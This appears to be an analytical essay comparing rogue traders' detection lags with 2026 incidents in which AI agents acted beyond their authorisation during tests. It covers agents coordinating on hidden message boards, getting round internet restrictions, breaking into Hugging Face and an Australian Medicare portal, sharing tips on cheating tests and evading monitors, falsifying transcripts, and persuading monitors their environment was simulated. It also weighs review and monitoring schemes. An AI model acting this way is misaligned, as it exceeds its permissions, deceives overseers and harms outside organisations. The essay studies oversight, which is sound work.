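| An agent leaves a file on an internal service that supplies software | 20 April | 91 |
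| An agent tries to reach the internet without permission and fails | 8 May | 73 |
| Agents reach the internet without permission | 26 May | 55 |
| Agents regain internet access after OpenAI's repairs | 8 July | 12 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 |

The file of 20 April is a weak starting point, because OpenAI had given the agents access to that service and the file did no harm. For the whole chain of events, 26 May is better, because by then the agents had done something OpenAI had tried to prevent. Counting from 11 July gives the time that the attack itself went unnoticed.

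OpenAI staff saw parts of what was happening well before 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

| Date in 2026 | Days before 20 July | What OpenAI saw | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 55 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The agents carry on |
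| 27 June | 23 | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity, and responders trace it to test agents using the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | 15 | The software service has failed, and responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | 3 | Hugging Face has announced that it was attacked | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
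| 19 July | 1 | The monitoring tool flags new activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stops the tests and investigates |

The message board was a set of notes that the agents left for one another on the software service. For the first 32 of the 55 days, one team had seen it, but the company as a whole did not respond. For the next eight, the incident responders knew about it and let the test run. For the last 15, OpenAI treated the episode as a security fault it had fixed, and the leaders of incident response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Société Générale's staff made a similar mistake with Kerviel when they closed an alert because the anomaly behind it had gone away.

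OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert of 19 July came six days after that attack had ended and concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own systems. While clearing up, responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learnt that it was responsible. Hugging Face would probably have worked it out eventually, because its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

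Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after they broke in and a week before OpenAI made the link.

### What grew before 20 July

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining the agents' records. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

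More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message. The number grew to 1,200 over the next five days, doubling about once a day. This rate is a poor guide to how fast such behaviour spreads by itself, because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Many agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity fell.

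The agents' access to Hugging Face grew faster still. They went from running commands on one part of its system to controlling several groups of linked computers in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and copied four private collections of source code. The attack was over within three days, so the damage would have been no smaller if OpenAI had noticed in five days rather than nine. Hugging Face limited the damage by cutting off access, and it also helped that so many runs ended.

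An earlier response might have prevented the attack, but stopping the test on 27 June would not have been enough. OpenAI stopped the compromised service on 5 July and rebuilt it, but the agents were back on the internet less than two days after it came back online. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to recognise that its agents were cooperating and looking for ways out, rather than fix the flaw they had used.

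OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. If that training rewarded agents for using them, the delay in detection made the behaviour more common in later agents. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because METR did not study how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI set the terms of METR's work, including the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, so what is known about May and early June depends on OpenAI's own account. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. His criticism matters more for questions such as how widespread the behaviour was than for the dates of the missed warnings, which embarrass OpenAI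 and which it had no obvious reason to invent.

### The German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a message board for about two months. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, or about 250 a day. The agents used these edits to share tips on cheating in tests, hacking and avoiding human monitors.

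The wiki's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June. The agents tried to carry on, and one posted directions to a backup page. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI viewed the site, so the researchers concluded that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If they were right, OpenAI took about two months to notice the agents, and outsiders noticed first.

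OpenAI did not say when it learnt of the activity. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September, quoting unnamed employees who had known for weeks. The employees also said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Disclosure therefore took at least several weeks, and possibly longer, since the moderators had been deleting pages since June.

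OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious within two. Nolan found that no American law required a report.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for statistics on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it struggled to get the figures, it went beyond what the public could see, copied internal files and created its own, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's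 medical records.

Emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament in November show who knew what and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws this sequence from them:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the break-in | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
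| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office has heard about it |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the break-in on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the break-in and another 29 to tell the government. Albanese's announcement came 14 days after that.

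The disclosure lag was about half as long as Daiwa's. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A month is a reasonable time to establish what an agent did across several systems, but OpenAI could have warned the agency of the flaw first and sent the details later. The checking also did not settle the facts. On 10 September, OpenAI told the agency by email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys, but by the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Either the email was wrong or OpenAI was using "credentials" in two senses.

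The email also went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI later apologised and admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better".

The damage seems to have grown little during the 83 days. The break-in took place around four or five in the morning, and in its email OpenAI reported no sign of continuing access. But the flaw in the government system remained, and from 12 August OpenAI knew about it while the system's owner did not.

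### Intrusions that only the developers found

Services Australia learnt of the break-in from OpenAI. At a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might have gone unnoticed without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, but few of those cases have public dates.

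Agents built by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, broke into three organisations during tests, and those organisations did not notice either. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. The earliest break-in was therefore not made public for between 91 and 120 days. That period includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the break-in and the time it then took to disclose it, so it can't show how quickly Anthropic noticed.

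On 15 October, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, announced a similar case on a larger scale. Several AI developers had reported that their agents entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents had read business records, some of them personal or confidential. According to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, none of the organisations had detected the access. CERT-In did not name the developers or the organisations, and without dates for the intrusions, outsiders cannot calculate how long they went unnoticed.

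iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* points out that governments now depend on developers to report what their own agents have done. Bank regulators were less dependent on banks, since they could send in examiners, although the examiners at Daiwa missed the losses anyway. At Hugging Face and DseWiki, outsiders noticed within days or weeks. Everywhere else, the lag lasted until the developer chose to look.

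This comparison excludes agents that do what a criminal tells them to, because they are not exceeding their operator's instructions. CERT-In also found campaigns against Indian companies that used such agents. An agent that sought access to the cloud accounts of Perplexity, an AI search company, would likewise count only if it had disobeyed whoever was running it. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that attack in December.

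### The lags side by side

OpenAI caught one incident much sooner. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and had published an account by 25 September.

| Incident | First unauthorised act | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
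|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, the attack | 11 July | 9 days | none to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public |
| Hugging Face, from the first internet access | 26 May | 55 days | 16 days |
| German wiki | unclear | about two months, if OpenAI ended it on discovery | at least several weeks |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | at most 54 days | 29 days to the agency, 43 to the public |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April | 91 to 120 days for both lags together | |
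| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | at most 5 days for both lags together | |

The 16 days in the second row run to 5 August, when OpenAI described the events of May at a security conference. The disclosure lag was shortest where the victim already knew. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it traced the attack, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Services Australia knew nothing and waited 29 days to be told. OpenAI may have hurried only when it expected to be found out, but the Hugging Face attack was also far more serious than the Medicare one, which is reason enough to treat it as more urgent.

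All of these detection lags are shorter than the seven months it took to detect the Petro-Diamond trader, the shortest lag among the nine trading cases. But they are not independent. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a review of earlier training and testing, which the Hugging Face attack had prompted. If the agent had broken into the portal on 1 April, the same review would have produced a lag of 133 days instead of 54. The 54-day lag therefore mostly reflects when OpenAI did the review, and only slightly how hard the break-in was to find.

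### Concealment and unread records

A lag in detection is due to concealment if the records would have misled anyone who read them at the time, as Iguchi's custody statements misled Daiwa's inspectors. Someone who read the records of the agents at Hugging Face would have seen nearly everything, because the agents left their messages on a service that OpenAI ran, and OpenAI kept transcripts of their actions and written reasoning.

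Concealment therefore explains little or none of the 55 days. Inattention explains part of them and misjudgement explains the rest, because the responders who investigated on 27 June found the message board but didn't think it mattered enough to stop the test.

At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent, contained false entries, which recorded a different command from the one the agent had run. The cases METR noticed were all small trials, but it warned that it could have missed more skilful falsification.

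In their written reasoning, the agents planned to deceive the software that scored the test, which they expected to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the plan still matters because a transcript that misleads a scoring program would also mislead a person. However, the agents had to take visible steps before they could falsify anything, and by 13 July METR had seen no sign that they could change entries already made.

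The German wiki is the clearest case of hiding from people, since the agents advised one another on how to avoid human monitors and tried to evade the moderators. But the website was public, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so anyone who looked at the list of recent edits could have guessed where the accounts came from. Concealment may have prolonged the activity after the moderators intervened in June, but it can't explain why the activity went on for weeks before that.

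The published accounts of the Medicare and Indian cases don't describe any attempt by the agents to hide. In both cases, the developers found the intrusions when they went through their own records.

This evidence probably understates how often agents conceal what they do, because a well-hidden act has no discovery date and can't appear in the table. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found deceptive behaviour in about 25 of the 44 incidents it analysed. In five incidents, or 11 per cent of the total, the agent's actions could have fooled users even on closer inspection. The trading cases likewise leave out any rogue trading that was never discovered.

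Reading the records is also hard. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and at the time of the Australian hearing it was working through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. METR's researchers could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. Examining a million transcripts as closely would cost about $300 million. Cheaper screening could pick out suspicious transcripts, but it can also miss some.

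OpenAI claims that the monitoring it applies to its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. METR did not check the claim, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers. If the claim is true, OpenAI already had monitoring that could have detected the attack sooner, but was not using it where its models were least restricted.

### What the test setting changes

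None of the dated incidents involved an agent that a customer was using. Models in tests often run without the safeguards of the commercial version, as OpenAI's research model did, so they probably break rules more often. Monitoring was also weaker in the tests. These differences suggest that unauthorised acts in ordinary use would be rarer and found sooner. However, a customer's staff may know far less about AI than OpenAI's do, and the victims have a poor record of noticing intrusions.

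Test records make the dates of the agents' actions unusually precise. OpenAI could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face almost minute by minute, whereas Société Générale's inspectors could establish only that Kerviel's unauthorised trading had begun by June 2005. Errors in the agents' start dates are therefore likely to be small, except where a developer has not finished its review.

Tests also end on a schedule. A trader with a hidden loss comes back the next morning and usually has to keep trading or confess, so the loss can grow until someone stops him. Many of the agents at Hugging Face stopped because their runs had finished, and the agent at the Medicare portal seems to have left within about an hour. The short lags are weak evidence of how much an agent could have done with the same task for a year.

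The agents also had less control over the records that could expose them. Iguchi kept the books on his own trades for eleven years. OpenAI's agents could post messages and falsify a few entries, but the company kept the transcripts, and the agents had no say in whether anyone read them. An agent in a finance or operations department might well prepare the reports its supervisors rely on, which would give it control closer to Iguchi's than any agent in these tests had.

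## What the traders' lags suggest about an AI agent with similar latitude

If a company let an AI agent make payments, keep the accounts and answer the finance team's questions about them, the agent would have much the same latitude as Iguchi had at Daiwa, where he hid his losses for eleven years. But an agent works far faster than he did, many copies of it can run at once, and its developer can record everything it does, so his eleven years are a poor forecast of how long an agent could go undetected. A better forecast depends on whether the lag is best counted in days, actions or chances to be caught.

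### The parts of a trader's latitude

| What the trader had | Example | The agent's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Power to commit the firm | Leeson held Nikkei futures worth ten times Barings' capital | Tool permissions |
| Influence over the records | Iguchi managed the staff who produced the custody balances | Write access to logs and accounts |
| Being the one asked to explain | Staff took their queries about Kerviel's trades to Kerviel | Reports on its own work |
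| Years in the same job | Hamanaka headed Sumitomo's copper team for nearly nine years | Run length, and notes passed between runs |
| Accomplices | Four traders at NAB made false entries together | Number of copies |

Tool permissions are the actions that the software around an agent lets it take, such as sending a payment or changing a database. They can be stricter than a trader's limits. Adoboli's position probably reached 236 times his overnight limit because nothing blocked the orders, whereas software can refuse any payment above a set amount. But somebody has to configure the software correctly. Anthropic describes four break-ins during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

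The developer's software normally records a transcript of an AI agent's actions. Société Générale had nothing like this for Kerviel. But the agent may also write the company's records, such as invoices and ledger entries. An auditor usually reads the ledger rather than the transcript, so an agent that keeps the ledger controls what the auditor sees.

Anthropic has already relied too heavily on models' explanations of their own conduct. On 30 July 2026 it called three of the break-ins closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that it should not have made strong claims based only on what they had written. When researchers later questioned one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, it gave inconsistent answers and admitted possible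 harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

An agent's run length is harder to match with a trader's years in a job. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), long-running models may work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. The runs behind Anthropic's break-ins lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The trader at Petro-Diamond went undetected for seven months, the shortest lag of the nine. But if each morning's run starts from the previous day's notes, a false entry can remain after the run that made it has ended. OpenAI's agents left one another such notes on their message board.

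### Who has drawn the comparison

In an article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly, McCallum compares rogue traders with AI agents and calls the danger the "Rogue Operator Threat". McCallum expects companies to give agents more freedom than the agents need and too little oversight. More money may be at risk than with rogue traders, because companies in many industries will use agents, not only investment banks. An agent that wipes a production database gets caught at once, so McCallum worries more about one that records sales that never took place. It could continue until an investor's due diligence or a budget review made someone check the records against actual sales.

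The imaginary sales agent is more like Iguchi than Leeson, whom McCallum uses as an example, because false sales records needn't drain cash every day as Leeson's losses did. McCallum also oversimplifies in saying that the Kobe earthquake brought Leeson's trades to light, since Leeson kept trading for five weeks after it.

McCallum would adapt the remedies that trading firms use. The agent would need a person's approval to place more than ten orders an hour, the company would periodically clear the agent's memory or replace the agent with a new one, and employees would cross-check its work. The size of orders also needs a limit, because orders of €47 million each, placed ten an hour for 13 eight-hour days, would have built Kerviel's last position.

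Replacing an AI agent is like sending a trader on compulsory holiday, except that the trader's stand-in is a different person, who may question what a colleague accepted. A new copy of the same model will probably judge the records much as the old one did. In one of Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same real company. Clearing an agent's memory doesn't remove any false entries from the ledger.

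Economists have a large body of theory about what happens when a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose aims differ and whom the principal can't fully watch. The economist Robin Hanson drew on it to answer Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described ways AI systems could gradually gain influence at people's expense. Hanson argued that the literature had not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones.

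Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* with examples of monarchs whose advisers overthrew them. Richard III deposed Edward V of England while serving as his protector. The main administrator of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents whom strong institutions punish for the worst abuses, and that nobody should count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. One reader objected that he had picked only rulers who fell, and that the useful evidence would be whether child rulers fell more often than adults. The same objection applies to the list of famous rogue traders.

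The traders worked under strong institutions, and courts sent Hamanaka, Rusnak, Kerviel and Adoboli to prison. But the threat of prison didn't get them caught sooner, and it may have given them a reason to keep hiding. This supports Armstrong's doubts about detection, at least for agents who conceal what they do.

Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they don't cover a bank that doesn't know which false trades its systems will accept. Very few give the agent better judgement than the principal. The models also focus on agency rents, the extra reward an agent gets because the principal can't watch closely. Kerviel's bonus for 2007 was €300,000, and Société Générale lost about 16,000 times as much. So even if Hanson is right that abler agents don't extract larger rents, the literature would still be a poor guide to losses of this kind.

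### Converting the lag by calendar time

The simplest way to apply the traders' lags to an AI agent is to assume that it would go undetected for as long as a trader did. The median lag in the nine cases is two years and seven months. The longest dated lag for an AI agent is shorter, but it has grown since Anthropic's first disclosure. In August 2026, Anthropic found a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had gone unnoticed for six to eight months, about as long as the trading at Petro-Diamond lasted.

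The absence of longer lags proves little, because an agent discovered in December 2026 after two years and seven months would have had to start in May 2024, when few companies let agents work unattended.

Calendar time matters for checks such as an annual audit or an investor's due diligence, whose dates don't depend on how fast the agent works. If only those checks would expose it, the agent could go undetected for as long as a trader and do far more in the meantime. There is no obvious reason why other checks should take as many months to expose an agent as they take to expose a person.

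### Converting by number of actions

Three of the cases have a published count of hidden or unauthorised transactions. The table assumes an agent takes one action every ten seconds without a break. It compares one agent with 100 copies sharing the work equally.

| Case | Recorded count | Trader's lag | One agent | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daiwa | 30,000 unauthorised transactions | 11 years 1 month | 3.5 days | 50 minutes |
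| Société Générale | 1,071 false entries | 2 years 7 months | 3 hours | under 2 minutes |
| Macquarie | more than 400 fictitious trades | about 20 months | 67 minutes | 40 seconds |

The conversion by actions looks like a poor way to predict a lag. If the number of actions decided when an employer noticed, the counts should vary less than the lags do. But the largest count is up to 75 times the smallest, while the longest of these three lags is less than seven times the shortest. That is partly because the counts measure different things. But OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki before the edits stopped, about 14 times Kerviel's number of false entries.

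Société Générale's inspectors found 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, about one for every 27 false entries. The alerts came over some 19 months, about two a month, and went to several departments. An agent that made the same entries in three hours, and set off alerts at the same rate per entry, would produce all 39 in those three hours. Someone who saw them together would find them hard to dismiss as a series of booking errors. An agent's speed would therefore make it easier to catch if its alerts go to one place and somebody reads them the same day.

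### Converting by number of reviews

Kerviel passed about 30 month-end closes. An agent that could pass as many reviews would go undetected for seven months if its employer reviewed it weekly, a month if the reviews were daily, and 15 hours if they were every half hour.

The result depends heavily on which reviews are counted. Kerviel also passed three year-ends and worked through about 650 trading days on which the bank's systems recorded his trades. An agent under daily review would go undetected for three days if only the year-ends counted as reviews, and for 21 months if each day's records did. The month-end close is a reasonable middle choice because someone had to approve his results each time, though in March 2007 Kerviel himself approved them for his main accounts.

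At Allfirst, Cronin received about 150 daily reports of Rusnak's turnover before he became suspicious, five times the number of month-end closes in Kerviel's case. The comparison is rough because the reports gave only turnover, which made them a weaker check than a full close. Repetition probably weakened them further, since a manager who has accepted a figure one day has little reason to question a similar one the next. A concealment that would survive 30 monthly reviews may well survive more than 30 daily ones.

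The AI agents, most of which hid little, passed far fewer reviews than the traders did. OpenAI's staff had looked at parts of the activity on four dated occasions before they traced the Hugging Face attack to their own agents. There is no record of any review of Anthropic's January break-in before staff found it while assembling files for METR. The company's first scan, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, did not include it.

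It is still most useful to convert the traders' lags into a number of reviews, because an employer can choose how often it reviews. An agent that hides its actions as well as Kerviel did might go undetected for 30 review intervals, which is a fair starting estimate. An agent that leaves an honest transcript should be caught within one or two, if the reviewer knows what to look for.

### How soon developers review their agents

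Developers published several statements in 2026 about how quickly they review agents. OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents checks each session within 30 minutes after it ends, IT Brief UK reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes continuous monitoring of training and tests in which strong models use tools. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact.

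| Setting | When the review happens |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | Within 30 minutes of the end of a session |
| OpenAI's strongest models in training and tests with tools, since August 2026 | During the run, with an alert intended within 30 minutes of the monitor raising a concern |
| Anthropic's tests, before August 2026 | Mostly afterwards, on a sample |
| Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests, since August 2026 | Before the software carries out an action that a classifier flags |

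A review at the end of a session comes too late for long runs. In the longest of Anthropic's break-ins, the first unauthorised act could have gone unreviewed for up to 34 and a half hours, and in a week-long run it could go unreviewed for a week. OpenAI's 30-minute target for training and tests starts when the monitor raises a concern, so it excludes the time before the monitor notices anything. The only dated incident since then, on 20 September, took OpenAI at most five days to find and disclose, which is compatible with the target but doesn't confirm that OpenAI meets it.

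### A loss that grows between reviews

The growth model can combine a review interval with a growing loss. The calculation rests on five assumptions, none of which anyone has measured for an AI agent:

- The first hidden loss is $10,000.
- The loss grows steadily. In the slow case it doubles every 34 days, as Kerviel's exposure did in the first half of 2007. In the fast case it doubles every day, roughly like the number of agents on OpenAI's message board.
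- Each review has one chance in 30 of exposing the loss, so the average concealment lasts 30 reviews.
- Reviews are independent, so passing one makes the next neither easier nor harder to pass.
- The agent never runs out of money, and the loss stops growing on discovery.

Suppose a loss starts at L₀ and grows exponentially at rate g. Reviews take place at intervals of T, and each has a chance p of exposing the loss. After n reviews, the loss is L₀·e^(gnT), and the chance that it is still hidden is (1 − p)ⁿ. The mean loss is finite only if (1 − p)·e^(gT) is less than 1.

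| Loss doubles every | Review every | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance of more than $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 days | 30 minutes | $10,100 | $10,100 | practically nil |
| 34 days | day | $15,300 | $25,100 | 0.05% |
| 34 days | week | $197,000 | no finite value | 34% |
| day | 30 minutes | $13,500 | $17,600 | 0.002% |
| day | day | $21bn | no finite value | 82% |
| day | week | more than any firm could fund | no finite value | 100% |

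Daily review contains a loss that grows at Kerviel's rate, but under weekly review the loss has about a one in three chance of passing $1 million. If the loss doubles every day, daily review is useless, but review every half hour works well. Under these assumptions, the mean loss stays finite only if the employer reviews the agent more than 20 times in the time the loss takes to double. That requires a review at least every 40 hours at Kerviel's rate and every 70 minutes if the loss doubles daily.

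If each review had an even chance of exposing the loss, the employer would need only slightly more than one review per doubling time. Raising the chance from one in 30 to one in two therefore helps as much as reviewing 20 times as often. Calling the supposed counterparty, as Allfirst and Société Générale eventually did, is one of these more effective reviews.

The fast case is almost certainly too pessimistic about financial losses, because a hidden financial loss needs funds as well as participants. A firm can also cap an agent's spending. The cap has to cover obligations as well as payments, because Leeson collected cash when he sold options and owed far more later.

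### Why an agent might be caught sooner

Investigators can search an agent's whole history, which they could never do with a trader's. Société Générale's inspectors did not review all of Kerviel's calls and e-mails. After the January break-in came to light, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the search. Together they found the four known break-ins and no others as serious.

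Automated monitors also seem to have a much better than one-in-30 chance of recognising these incidents. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three break-ins it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that can block an action reliably caught all three. The classifiers that stop dangerous actions in its commercial coding product would have blocked two, and monitors that read transcripts afterwards caught two. But three incidents are a very small test, and Anthropic developed some of the monitors after learning of the break-ins.

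Unlike the banks, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't quickly rule out a serious alert. When its monitor identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. Société Générale let Kerviel keep trading while it questioned him. Under OpenAI's rule, the bank would have suspended his trading over the alert of 7 January 2008, because nobody questioned him until the next day.

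Pausing an agent is much less disruptive than sending a trader home on suspicion, and its developer can study it while it is stopped. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it misbehaved, replayed some of the earlier cases with new safeguards, and restored limited access. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor.

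Anthropic reran its models from chosen points in the break-ins with altered evidence, a test no bank could have run on Kerviel's decisions in January 2008. It also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real systems.

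### Why the harm might come faster or last longer

If detection took even an hour, an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. At the same rate, 1,200 agents, as many as used OpenAI's message board, would take 432,000.

Copies of an agent are also unreliable at exposing one another's misconduct. A colleague exposed the traders at NAB, whereas about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack they had learnt of from other agents. Copies don't always cooperate, since each of Anthropic's break-ins involved a single agent. But the four runs that attacked the same company show that copies can repeat a mistake without contact. An employer that uses one model for many jobs may therefore have the same hidden problem in all of them.

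A complete log helps only if somebody reads it. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic first disclosed went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI's disclosure came before anyone could find out whether they would have, but Anthropic has not described another check that was about to find them. Webull reports a less serious case in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

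Sometimes the monitoring has failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, an Anthropic classifier meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on a platform where contractors gave feedback on its models. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), about 50,000 people had 133 million conversations there. A setting intended for internal tests had switched off both the blocking and the logs that would have marked suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic later searched the conversations, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that did not come from its own teams or deliberate tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that they found no clearly concerning misuse.

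No agent disobeyed anyone in that case, but a control failed for about eleven months without the company noticing. At UBS, a report on late and altered futures trades did not work until three weeks before Adoboli confessed. An employer that calculates detection lags from its review schedule has to know that the reviews are taking place.

People can also overrule a monitor that is right. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some flags on faulty training exercises as false alarms, so models trained on them for longer than they should have. Exercises that a model can pass by cheating seem to encourage worse behaviour later. The staff who closed the alerts on Kerviel made the same kind of error, and an agent would produce far more alerts for people to review.

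The hardest failures to correct may come from using AI models to check one another. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of research agents, and it flagged cheating attempts in 39, or 2.4 per cent. The company was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the attempts, because the agents' attempts to misbehave still tended to appear in their written reasoning. Nobody has published a count of the attempts it missed.

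In the test on the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor that read the transcript afterwards accepted the model's written argument that its environment was simulated. Reading the same transcript more often would probably not help. If a reviewer catches two-thirds of hidden losses at the first look and never catches the rest, reviewing every half hour instead of every day won't catch the remaining third, which will keep growing until the money runs out or someone else notices.

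A model of the same kind can judge the evidence better if it doesn't see the explanation. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that its tools had returned during the break-in, without the reasoning that led up to each one. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real. Daiwa's inspectors would have had the same advantage if they had asked Bankers Trust directly.
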